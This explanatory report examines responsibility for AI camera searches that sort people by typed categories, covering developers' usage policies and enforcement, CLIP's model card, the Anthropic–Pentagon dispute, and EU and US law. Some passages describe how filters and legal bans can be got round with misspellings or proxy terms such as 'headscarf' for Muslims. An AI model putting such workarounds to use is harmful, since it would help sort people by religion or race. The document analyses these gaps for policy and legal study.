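OpenAI grants partners exceptions case by case, after considering the proposed use and its safeguards. Each exception applies only to that partner and that use. Government customers must still keep human judgement in high-stakes decisions, and OpenAI's separate principles for national security work restrict the use of its tools for mass domestic surveillance.

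Anthropic may adapt its restrictions by contract to the "public mission and legal authorities" of some government customers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Meta invites government agencies to send a detailed request if the Llama rules forbid what they want to do. Google may waive its rules for any user, government or not, where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harms.

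Clauses that allow exceptions for government agencies make the published policies a poor guide to what those agencies may do. Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's lists the agencies that have exceptions or the terms they agreed to. A citizen who reads that Anthropic bans predictive policing cannot tell whether a particular agency has a contract that allows it.

Developers sometimes hold to their rules when a government objects. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing the news site Semafor, reported that Anthropic had annoyed the White House by refusing to let its models be used for certain law enforcement surveillance tasks. An early version of Anthropic's policy already prohibited businesses from using its products for predictive policing and social scoring. When Anthropic rewrote its law enforcement rules in August 2025, it said the wording was clearer but the restrictions were the same.

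### What the developer can see

A developer can enforce its policy most directly when it hosts the model, so that customers send their requests to its servers. The developer can then inspect the requests, classify them with software and close the accounts of customers who break the rules.

OpenAI used to check applications before they launched. The changelog in its policy records that from October 2022 programmers no longer had to wait for approval, and from November 2022 they no longer had to register their applications. OpenAI said it would instead monitor for violations, using both automated and manual methods. Its 2026 policy requires advance approval again, but only for certain customers, including police, national security agencies and platforms that resell direct access to its models.

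The other developers describe similar methods. Anthropic may warn customers or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. Google combines automated systems with human review, according to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Meta also offers hosted models through a programming interface. Under terms that ConductAtlas archived, it keeps what customers send for as long as it needs to detect and respond to violations.

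Developers can enforce their policies partly through training. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that many developers train their models to avoid answers that would violate their policies. For example, the risks Meta listed for training Llama 2 correspond to the bans in that model's licence. This works only for generative models, since a contrastive model cannot decline a request.

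Outsiders know little about how well these policies and their enforcement work. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a 2024 post from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models that shares its title with the paper, reports that all ten leading developers it examined had published their restrictions. Only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

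Even a developer that hosts its model may not know how it is being used. If a camera company builds its search on a hosted model, requests from a hospital, a shop and a police force may all reach the developer through the camera company's account. The developer sees a picture and the words "red jacket", but can't tell from these who typed the words or why, and the rules on policing depend on both.

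Developers deal with this by making the vendor responsible. Meta's terms for its hosted models, for example, make customers responsible for their own users' compliance. But if the vendor does nothing, the developer's main remedy is to suspend the vendor, which would also cut off the hospital. That is a severe penalty for one officer's search, and a developer may hesitate to impose it on a large customer.

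When people download a model's weights and run it themselves, the developer doesn't receive their requests. Llama 4's licence still binds the people who accept it, so Meta would have a legal claim against a company that broke the rules. To pursue it, Meta would first have to learn of the violation, establish that the product runs on Llama and find out who is responsible. Meta provides an email address for reports, so it depends partly on other people noticing violations. A person whom a shop's software has labelled "thief" is unlikely to know about the label or which model produced it.

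A licence can withhold permission from whole groups. Meta does not license Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people who live in the European Union or companies based there. The restriction doesn't apply to end users of products that include the models. A Danish shop may therefore use a product that an American company built on Llama 4's image abilities, although a Danish camera company would get no licence to build the same product.

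| How people get the model | What the developer sees | What the developer can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | Requests, but not always who made them or why | Train the model to refuse, block requests, warn customers, close accounts |
| Downloadable, with restrictions in the licence | Nothing, unless someone reports it | Make a legal claim against the licensee |
| Downloadable, with restrictions only in a model card | Nothing, unless someone reports it | Object publicly |

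### CLIP's model card and its licence

The last row matters most for camera search. OpenAI published CLIP with a model card, a short document that describes a model's purpose and limitations. In it, OpenAI put every deployed use of CLIP out of scope, commercial or not. It advised against even limited image search unless someone had first tested the model thoroughly on that task with a fixed set of categories. Its reason was that CLIP's performance varied with the categories supplied, as its researchers had found when they added "child" to their label set. OpenAI also ruled out surveillance and facial recognition, however well the model performed, because the field lacked testing norms and checks to ensure fair use.

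LAION, the German non-profit that created the LAION datasets, trained several of the largest OpenCLIP models. Its model cards for them repeat OpenAI's limits on deployment and surveillance.

OpenAI and LAION both released their models under the MIT licence, which is common in open-source software. It lets anyone use, change and sell the material for any purpose, as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. A model card isn't a contract, so a company that ignores its advice hasn't broken a promise to the developer.

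Verkada's camera search, which runs on OpenCLIP, departs from that advice. It is a commercial product for security cameras, and nobody can test it on a fixed set of categories because it doesn't have one. If Verkada uses weights that LAION released on these terms, it has gone against the model card without violating the licence.

OpenAI's influence on Verkada comes from its hosted moderation service, to which Verkada sends its customers' queries. OpenAI could in principle withdraw that service from a company that broke its policy. Verkada would then lose part of its filter, but the search model would keep running because Verkada doesn't need OpenAI's permission to use it.

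OpenAI and LAION could have written their advice into a licence, as Meta did with Llama. They would still have had trouble detecting violations, but a company as visible as Verkada, which names the model in a white paper, would have been easy to find, and its lawyers would probably have read the licence. Licence restrictions seem more likely to deter established vendors than a programmer working alone.

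### Banned accounts and threat reports

Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. The figure shows that Anthropic enforces its rules on a large scale. It doesn't show how many violations it misses. If *V* accounts break the rules, the developer catches a share *d* of them, and it bans *F* innocent accounts by mistake, the number of bans is

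$$B = dV + F$$

Even if none were mistaken, 1.45 million bans could mean that Anthropic caught about 97% of 1.5 million violators, or 5% of 29 million. If the number of bans doubles next year, the cause could be more misuse, better detection or more mistakes.

The total of 1.45 million banned accounts also covers different kinds of offence, because Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its terms of service and its rules on supported countries as well as its usage policy. It doesn't show how many of the accounts, if any, had sorted people by race or religion. It also doesn't show how many people were involved, since one spammer may open thousands of accounts and a vendor with one account may serve thousands of police officers.

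In its threat report of October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began publishing such reports in February 2024. It also said it had banned accounts that it suspected of links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs whom the authorities considered high-risk. Another had asked for help with plans and promotional material for a tool that would scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content.

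In these requests, people planning to sort a population by ethnicity asked a general-purpose model for help. OpenAI could see the requests only because it hosts ChatGPT. But the users wanted help with documents, and the proposed system would have used other software to compare bookings with police records. Banning the account wouldn't stop anyone from building that system, and the proposal doesn't establish that anyone built it.

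In its next report, in February 2026, OpenAI described banning accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, along with romance scammers and influence operations. NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) notes that several of the accounts had used ChatGPT alongside other tools. A banned user loses one of those tools but can look for a replacement, including a model with downloadable weights that nobody monitors.

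The reports contain only cases that OpenAI found and chose to publish, so they can't show how common such requests are. A user who asks for a "Uyghur warning system" is much easier to spot than one who asks for help comparing two columns of a spreadsheet, so the reports probably overrepresent users who described their purpose openly.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer loses little by closing an anonymous user's account, but holding a government to the same rules is harder, as Anthropic found in 2026.

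Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute as the appeals court described it. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26.

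Under the Pentagon's wording, only the law limits how AI is used, whereas Anthropic's wording lets a private company forbid uses that the law allows. This matters for sorting people because a government may be able to lawfully search and combine a great deal of information about its citizens, and a developer's policy might then be the only rule against it.

On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. This designation lets the government exclude a supplier's products on security grounds, and it also affected contractors. Three days later, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

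Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the government had acted under two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the retaliation was for criticising the government, which planned to appeal.

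*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier. But the Pentagon could not turn a contract dispute into a wider campaign in which federal agencies had to cut ties with Anthropic and military contractors could not do even unrelated business with it.

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled the opposite way on the other designation. Judges Katsas and Rao held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a national security risk of the kind the law covers. Judge Henderson dissented.

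The case matters to other developers because Anthropic was excluded after it refused to drop two restrictions. A developer can enforce a usage policy if it can change a model's behaviour or cut off access, and a customer can see the same power as a threat. An army has an understandable reason not to depend on software that its supplier might restrict during an operation. But if a government excludes developers for having this power, those that want its business have a reason to give up that power. The government could also run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, and the developer could then at most bring a legal claim.

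On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full appeals court to hear the case again. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

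The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and a rehearing wouldn't guarantee a different result. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would only protect a developer from punishment for refusing a government's terms, and the government could still buy from a developer that accepts them.

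## How the law divides the duties

A developer can exempt a favoured customer from its own usage policy but not from the law. The European Union has the most detailed legal rules on sorting people with AI. Most are in its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In the United States, courts and agencies mainly apply older laws on discrimination and consumer protection, and a few states have passed laws on AI.

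### Providers and deployers

The AI Act places most duties on two parties, the provider and the deployer. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market or into use under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. In camera search, the vendor is normally the provider and the police force or shop is the deployer. An American or Chinese vendor counts as a provider if it sells the system in the EU or if people use its output there.

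The person who types the category is usually neither the provider nor the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), employees are not deployers if they work within their employer's procedures and under its control. If a security guard types a forbidden category on duty, the EU AI Act's fines apply to the guard's employer. The Act uses the word "operator" for the companies in the supply chain, not for the guard.

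A programmer who runs a free model on a neighbour's photographs out of curiosity has no duties as a deployer, because the law exempts personal use. Other laws may still apply, and the Commission does not treat criminal activity as purely personal.

The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Ordinary police work is not exempt, so a vendor that sells the same camera search system to both detectives and intelligence officers has to comply.

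### The ban on predicting crime from traits

Article 5 of the Act bans certain practices outright. One ban covers AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of the person's traits. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or likely behaviour. The traits include nationality, place of residence, debts and type of car.

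The word "solely" limits the ban. A police force could try to avoid the ban by adding a trivial fact to a profile, so the European Commission wants any additional element to be "real, substantial and meaningful". The Act also exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

In the Commission's examples, police may not use AI to predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, car and marital status. But if they already suspect two people of planning an armed robbery, because of verified chats about buying weapons, they may use AI to combine crime data about places with the movements of the suspects' cars.

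An officer who types "criminal" into a camera search has no such facts, only people's appearance. It is still unclear whether the ban applies, because the Commission interprets it as covering crimes that someone may commit in future or may be attempting now, and the officer could claim to be looking for people who have already offended. That would be a strange exception, since a face is no better evidence of a past crime than of a future one.

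A European version of Flock's OS Investigate tool would be another hard case. Its list of people arrested more than twice in two years uses verifiable facts, so a police force could argue that it does not rely solely on profiling. But an old arrest isn't directly linked to a new burglary, so the explicit exception wouldn't obviously apply.

Shops have more freedom than police. The Commission applies the ban to private companies mainly when they act for the police, exercise public powers or must by law assess the risk of particular crimes, as banks must for money laundering. A company that profiles customers to protect its own interests normally falls outside the ban if the link to crime is "purely accidental and secondary". A search for "shoplifter" hardly fits that description, because it is directly about crime, but the Commission doesn't discuss such searches.

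### The ban on biometric categorisation

A second ban in Article 5 covers sorting people by certain sensitive traits. It applies only if all five of these conditions hold:

1. Someone markets the system, puts it into service for this purpose or uses it.
2. It is a biometric categorisation system, meaning one that assigns people to categories on the basis of their biometric data.
3. It categorises people individually, instead of describing a crowd as a whole.
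4. It does so from their biometric data.
5. The aim is to work out one of a few sensitive traits: someone's race, politics, union membership, religion or philosophy, sexual orientation or sex life.

The Act defines biometric data as personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a facial image. Clothes are not part of the body, and the European Commission excludes categorisation by clothes or accessories, "such as scarfs or crosses". It includes systems that claim to deduce religion from faces or tattoos, so a vendor can break the rule even if its product doesn't work.

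The Commission considers a system that claims to deduce race from a voice illegal, but not one that sorts people by skin or eye colour. An operator could therefore avoid the ban by typing "man with dark skin" instead of "Black man", even if the model returned much the same people.

The Act classes biometric categorisation by sensitive traits outside the ban as high-risk, which brings extra duties. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidance, lists ethnic origin, genetic data and health data. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the draft leaves out age and gender because EU data protection law doesn't treat them as specially protected data.

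A camera search for "Roma" would be illegal if the word names a race and high-risk if it names an ethnic origin. The Commission's guidance on the ban gives no test for telling the two apart.

The ban has two exceptions. The first is for a minor feature that is part of another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons, such as a filter that analyses a customer's face to show how a product would look on them. The second is for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. For example, a developer may need to label faces by race to check whether a model works equally well for everyone.

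The second exception also covers police work. The Commission gives the example of police sorting child abuse images by age, eye colour or scars to identify victims. A police force might argue that its stored camera footage is also a lawfully acquired dataset and that a typed search only filters it. If a court accepted this, police could search old footage for people of a particular religion without breaking the ban. They would still have to obey a separate EU directive on police data, which prohibits profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data.

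### What the Commission expects of general-purpose systems

The ban on biometric categorisation has no special rule for a product that accepts any word a user types. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission therefore asks each company to take the measures it is best placed to take, given its role and its control over the system.

Deployers are expected not to use a general-purpose system for a banned practice or bypass its safeguards. Providers should not sell a system that is reasonably likely to be used in a banned way. They should build in effective safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate, and exclude banned uses in their contracts. A deployer that uses a system for a banned purpose breaks the law whether or not the provider's contract forbids that use.

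The Commission accepts that providers can do less to prevent breaches of bans that depend on a specific purpose, including the two on crime prediction and biometric categorisation. Its example is emotion-recognition software, which the EU bans at work and in schools except for medical or safety reasons. The provider may not know where a customer is using the software, so it may have to rely mostly on instructions and contractual restrictions. If it learns that a particular customer is breaking the rules, it should act, and it is more likely to learn this if it runs the software on its own platform.

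A search for people by religion is easier to catch than misuse of emotion recognition, because the forbidden purpose is in the words the user types. A vendor that processes every query on its own servers, as Verkada does, can block the word "Muslim" without knowing anything about the customer. Such a vendor would have trouble claiming that it could do no more than give instructions.

These expectations are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the EU has since written a similar division of duties into law for another use of AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

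Under the new bans, a provider breaks the law if it intends its system to produce such material, or if the material is a foreseeable, reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system in order to produce the material. The lawmakers' examples of safeguards include training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and detecting abuse. The ban on biometric categorisation has no test for when a vendor has done enough, although a search box poses much the same problem.

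### When a deployer takes on the provider's duties

The Act permits high-risk uses but attaches duties to them. These uses include biometric categorisation, choosing job applicants and profiling people in criminal investigations. Providers must manage the system's risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the instructions, put trained people in charge of oversight and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

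Whether a system is high-risk depends on its *intended purpose*, meaning the use the provider describes in its manuals, advertising and technical documents. Having a person check the results does not change the classification. Providers can claim an exemption for minor tasks, including preparatory tasks (the Act's preamble mentions "searching") and any "narrow procedural task". But the exemption never covers profiling, and the European Commission says that scoring or ranking data goes beyond a narrow procedural task. A vendor whose software ranks people by how well they fit a typed trait would therefore have trouble claiming the exemption.

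Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A search box makes it easy to change a system's purpose. A shopping centre that buys camera search to find lost children and then uses it to sort visitors by ethnic origin would take on the provider's duties, even if it wrote no code.

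The shopping centre would struggle to perform these duties, because it didn't build the system and knows little about the model's training. The Digital Omnibus partly addresses this. The original vendor stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must give the centre, as the new provider, technical documents, information about known failures and access for testing. The vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The centre would then have to perform the duties without the vendor's documents, and would probably have to stop the high-risk use.

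This gives vendors a strong reason to forbid high-risk uses, but the prohibition has to be genuine. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that a vendor presents as broadly useful counts as high-risk if the vendor doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Prohibiting those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the vendor's examples or advertising promote them. In that case the vendor has been the provider of a high-risk system from the start, and the duties don't move to the customer.

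Verkada's announcement that customers were "no longer restricted to a predefined list" might count against the company under this test, and its published ban on searches by race and religion would count in its favour. The Commission consulted on a draft of the guidelines until July 2026, and even the final version would not be binding.

It is also unclear when typing in a category changes the system's purpose. A single search by one guard looks like misuse, while a permanent alert for a category, or a written instruction to search for it every day, looks more like a change of purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may settle this.

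The developer of the underlying model has a smaller role. If a vendor builds a high-risk system on someone else's model, the two must agree in writing on what information and technical help the developer will provide. Companies that publish free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. CLIP probably isn't one, because the Commission's 2025 guidance uses the ability to generate text, speech, images or video as a criterion for such models, and CLIP only scores how well images and text match. A vendor that builds on CLIP may therefore have to document the model even though its developer has no duty to provide information or help.

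### When the duties apply

The two bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and national authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2 of that year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether to fine its public bodies, so a police force may face no fine.

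The Digital Omnibus postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. For the uses discussed here, they will apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. It also postponed Article 25, so a deployer that turns an ordinary camera search into a high-risk one does not yet become its provider under the Act.

If a vendor puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the rules will apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A shop could therefore keep using an old camera search indefinitely without these duties, but a police force could do so only until the 2030 deadline.

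Article 50 of the Act requires deployers to tell people when they are exposed to a biometric categorisation system, with an exception for lawful systems used to fight crime. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, explains that the Omnibus deferred only one transparency duty, the labelling of synthetic content by systems already on the market. The duty to inform people has therefore applied since August 2, 2026.

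### One guard, two searches

Suppose a guard at a shopping centre in the EU follows the manager's orders and types "Muslim" into a camera search that works like Verkada's but has no filter for religion. This search easily meets most of the conditions for the ban, since the centre is using a system that assigns individuals to a category to infer their religion.

The uncertain condition is whether the system uses biometric data. Each visitor's picture shows their face and skin as well as their clothes, and the search doesn't separate them. The search is illegal if the match depends on faces, but the Commission's exclusion for clothing could apply if it depends only on headscarves. Neither the guard nor the shopping centre can tell which it depends on, but a company that searches pictures of whole people for a religion has weak grounds to claim that the model used only their clothes.

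If the search is illegal, the shopping centre is liable as the deployer. The guard acted on the employer's instructions and so is not liable. The vendor's position depends on what it did beforehand. Its system has no filter, so it could be accused of selling a system reasonably likely to be used in a banned way. If the vendor had blocked religions as search categories and the guard had got round the filter with a misspelling, the vendor could argue that it took reasonable measures.

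When the guard then types "headscarf", the search isn't biometric categorisation on the Commission's reading, even if the manager's purpose is the same and the same women appear in the results. It isn't high-risk as biometric categorisation either, and the vendor has no prohibited search term to block. The AI Act's ban depends on how the system sorts people, so a user can get around it by searching for a proxy.

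The treatment of similar phrases varies just as much.

| Phrase typed | Likely position under the Act's rules on biometric categorisation |
|---|---|
| "Muslim" | Banned if the match relies on faces or bodies |
| "headscarf" | Outside the rules |
| "Black man" | Banned if it counts as inferring race |
| "man with dark skin" | Not banned, on the Commission's reading |
| "Roma" | Banned as a race, or high-risk as an ethnic origin |
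| "woman" | Neither banned nor high-risk |

### Data protection law and the purpose of a search

The manager's purpose matters much more under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Most of its duties fall on the *controller*, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A *processor* handles data on the controller's behalf. In the example, the shopping centre is the controller because it decided to look for Muslims, and a vendor that only hosts the search is its processor.

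The GDPR prohibits companies from processing data that reveals someone's religion, race, political opinions or health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that this protection also covers data that reveals a sensitive trait only indirectly. In that case, the partner's name in a Lithuanian official's declaration could reveal the official's sexual orientation.

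The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, takes a similar view of cameras. Its guidelines on video devices treat footage as sensitive data if a company processes it to deduce a sensitive trait, but not merely because it shows someone's glasses or wheelchair. On this approach, searching for "headscarf" to find Muslims is illegal without an exception, and the shopping centre would struggle to find one. Typing the same word to find a lost child who is wearing a headscarf would be easier to defend.

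A vendor can also become a controller if it uses customers' footage for its own purposes, such as demonstrating its product to another buyer. The guard can too, because the Board regards an employee who takes the employer's data for private purposes as a controller of that use. A guard who searches for a religion out of personal prejudice could therefore be directly responsible under the GDPR, although little in the AI Act applies to such a person.

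People can claim compensation from controllers for distress as well as financial loss. But they first have to discover that someone searched for them, which is difficult when the only evidence is a line in the deployer's log. A separate directive replaces the GDPR for most police work and allows officers to process sensitive data only where strictly necessary.

### The new Product Liability Directive

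The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer for a defect without proving carelessness. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which could include the developer of a model inside a camera system. Free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a vendor that sells a product containing such software is responsible for that product.

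The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover discrimination or breaches of privacy by themselves. If a false match leads a guard to break a customer's arm, the customer might have a claim against the vendor, provided the software was defective and caused the injury. If the software ranks a customer first for "thief" and the guard only follows them around the shop, the customer would have to rely on other law.

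The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claims based on fault still depend on each country's law.

### Workday and the vendor as agent

American law has no general division between providers and deployers, and courts have to fit AI vendors into older categories. The leading case concerns written records rather than pictures. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and got none. He sued Workday rather than the employers, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

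Federal discrimination laws apply to employers and their agents. Workday argued that it was neither, since it only supplied software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency but allowed his claim that it was the employers' agent to proceed. She reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated part of their traditional role, rejecting applicants, to Workday's software. In May 2025 she allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40.

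Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated, but the reasoning bears directly on categories that customers type in. Lin distinguished Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer might use to filter applicants. Mobley alleged that Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than rigidly applying the employers' criteria.

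A vendor whose customers supply their own categories could argue that its product is closer to the spreadsheet. The argument is good if an employer types "five years' experience" and the software checks for exactly that. But if the employer types "reliable" without specifying how to assess that from a job application, the vendor has supplied much of the judgement through its model. The employer would remain liable for its own discrimination in either case.

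### Rite Aid and the duty to check

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has shown that a deployer can't simply blame its vendor. In December 2023 it announced a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. The software compared customers with photos of people staff suspected of theft or other misconduct, and alerted employees when it found a match.

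The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition software produced thousands of false matches, more often in areas with large Black or Asian populations. Staff followed customers, searched them or called the police, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC charged Rite Aid, and not the vendors, with failing to take reasonable precautions. The company had not tested the software's accuracy, kept out poor photographs or trained its staff properly. One vendor's contract had disclaimed any promise of accurate results.

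Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. Its software searched for particular faces rather than typed descriptions, so the case isn't a precedent about categories that users type in. But the same reasoning would apply to a shop that let guards search for "shoplifter" without asking whether the results meant anything.

### Colorado, Texas and Congress

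Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI discrimination in 2024. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs and housing. Lawmakers delayed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the new law, developers mainly have to give deployers information about their systems. Deployers have to tell people when they use AI in important decisions and explain unfavourable outcomes. These decisions don't include police camera searches.

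A Texas law in effect since January 1, 2026 forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Unequal results alone don't prove that intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

The Texas law also protects a company from liability when another person uses its AI system in a prohibited way. For a search box, this puts nearly all the responsibility on the customer. A vendor that sold an unfiltered camera search in Texas would probably not be liable if a customer typed a race, unless the vendor had intended the discrimination. In the EU, a regulator could ask the vendor why the search had no filter.

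The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would divide liability more evenly. It would let people sue developers over defective AI systems under federal product liability rules. Deployers would also be liable if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. A customer who typed a category that the vendor had forbidden might be liable as a deployer.

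### Who owes what

| Party | Duty | Source | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor, as provider | Not to market systems for banned crime prediction or biometric categorisation | AI Act, Article 5 | February 2, 2025 |
| Police force or shop, as deployer | Not to use systems in these ways, whatever the contract permits | AI Act, Article 5 | February 2, 2025 |
| Deployer | To tell people about biometric categorisation, with an exception for fighting crime | AI Act, Article 50 | August 2, 2026 |
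| Provider of a high-risk system | To manage risks, document the system and allow human oversight | AI Act, Chapter III | December 2, 2027 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | To follow instructions, assign trained staff and keep logs | AI Act, Article 26 | December 2, 2027 |
| Deployer that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose | To take on the provider's duties | AI Act, Article 25 | December 2, 2027 |
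| Developer whose model is part of a high-risk system | To agree in writing what help it will give, unless the open-source exemption applies | AI Act, Article 25 | December 2, 2027 |
| Whoever sets the purpose of a search | To have a legal basis, and a specific exception for sensitive data | GDPR | May 25, 2018 |
| Manufacturer of a product or component | To compensate people for injury, property damage or data loss from defects | Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after December 9, 2026 |
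| US employer, and possibly its vendor as agent | Not to discriminate in hiring | Federal discrimination laws; *Mobley v. Workday* | In force |
| US shop | To take reasonable precautions against harming customers | FTC Act; Rite Aid settlement | In force |
| Developer or deployer in Texas | Not to build or use AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully | Texas AI law | January 1, 2026 |
| Developer or deployer in Colorado | To inform deployers (developer) or the people affected (deployer) | Colorado AI law | January 1, 2027 |

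## Who ought to answer: the arguments

Under the EU's AI Act, a regulator can fine a shopping centre for a guard's search without penalising the guard. Most people would still say the guard did something wrong, and a search can wrong the person in the picture even where no law forbids it. Arguments about who ought to answer for a search are clearer when they separate several meanings of "responsible".

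### Cause, blame, liability and duty

Suppose a guard types "thief" into a camera search, the software ranks a customer first, and the guard follows her around the shop. Many people and companies share causal responsibility for this. The guard typed the word, the shop bought the product, the vendor built the search box and the developer chose the training data. The photographers whose pictures the developer used to teach the model the word "thief" also contributed, though few people would blame them.

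Moral responsibility is narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of it require that a person had some control over the outcome, was able to consider what might follow, and was free to act differently. The photographers do not meet the first two conditions.

Legal liability can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. Under strict liability, for example, a company has to compensate a victim even if nobody shows that it was careless. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a liable party, who steps forward to compensate, from an accountable party, who answers for blame.

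Someone can also have a duty to prevent future harm without being to blame for past harm. If a vendor learns on Monday that its filter lets through a newly coined slur, it may not be to blame for Sunday's searches. But it now has a duty to block the word, and it will be to blame for later searches if it does nothing.

Finally, answering requires someone to answer to. Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor must explain itself to a "forum" that can question it and may impose consequences. The customer in the example belongs in that forum, but she probably doesn't know that software ranked her, and in practice the forum is whoever obtains the search log.

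### The deployer

The most natural answer is the deployer. It decided to sort people, its operator picked the category, and its staff act on the result. It also knows things that nobody else in the chain knows. If the deployer is a shopping centre, for example, only the centre can tell whether a guard typed "headscarf" to find a lost child or to keep watch on Muslims. Most of the harm also happens at the deployer's end, because people are followed or arrested only when someone acts on the ranking.

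Some engineers like this answer too. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems. One, who made machine translation demonstrations, knew the output might be biased but believed "the final responsibility" lay with the client who deployed the service. Flock's agreement screen, on which officers accept responsibility for their searches, reflects the same view.

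The usual reply is that the model returns an answer to any category, however absurd, and that its developer knew this and said so in print in 2021. Agarwal and colleagues also warned that models like CLIP could make it easier to build surveillance tools and would let non-experts build AI systems. They recommended teaching users to design categories carefully. The developer therefore can't claim to be surprised when untrained people use its model badly.

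This reply shows that others share responsibility with the deployer, but it doesn't excuse the deployer. A guard who types a slur knows what the word means, regardless of what OpenAI published. The reply is stronger when the deployer lacks knowledge. A shop can't normally inspect the model behind its cameras, and nothing about a neat row of search results indicates that the pictures can't show who is a thief.

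The 2021 publication also counts partly in OpenAI's favour. If testing a model and publishing its faults only increased a developer's blame, developers would have a reason to stop testing. A published warning also shifts some responsibility to the people who should have read it, such as a vendor building a product on CLIP. A security guard using that product could hardly be expected to have read it.

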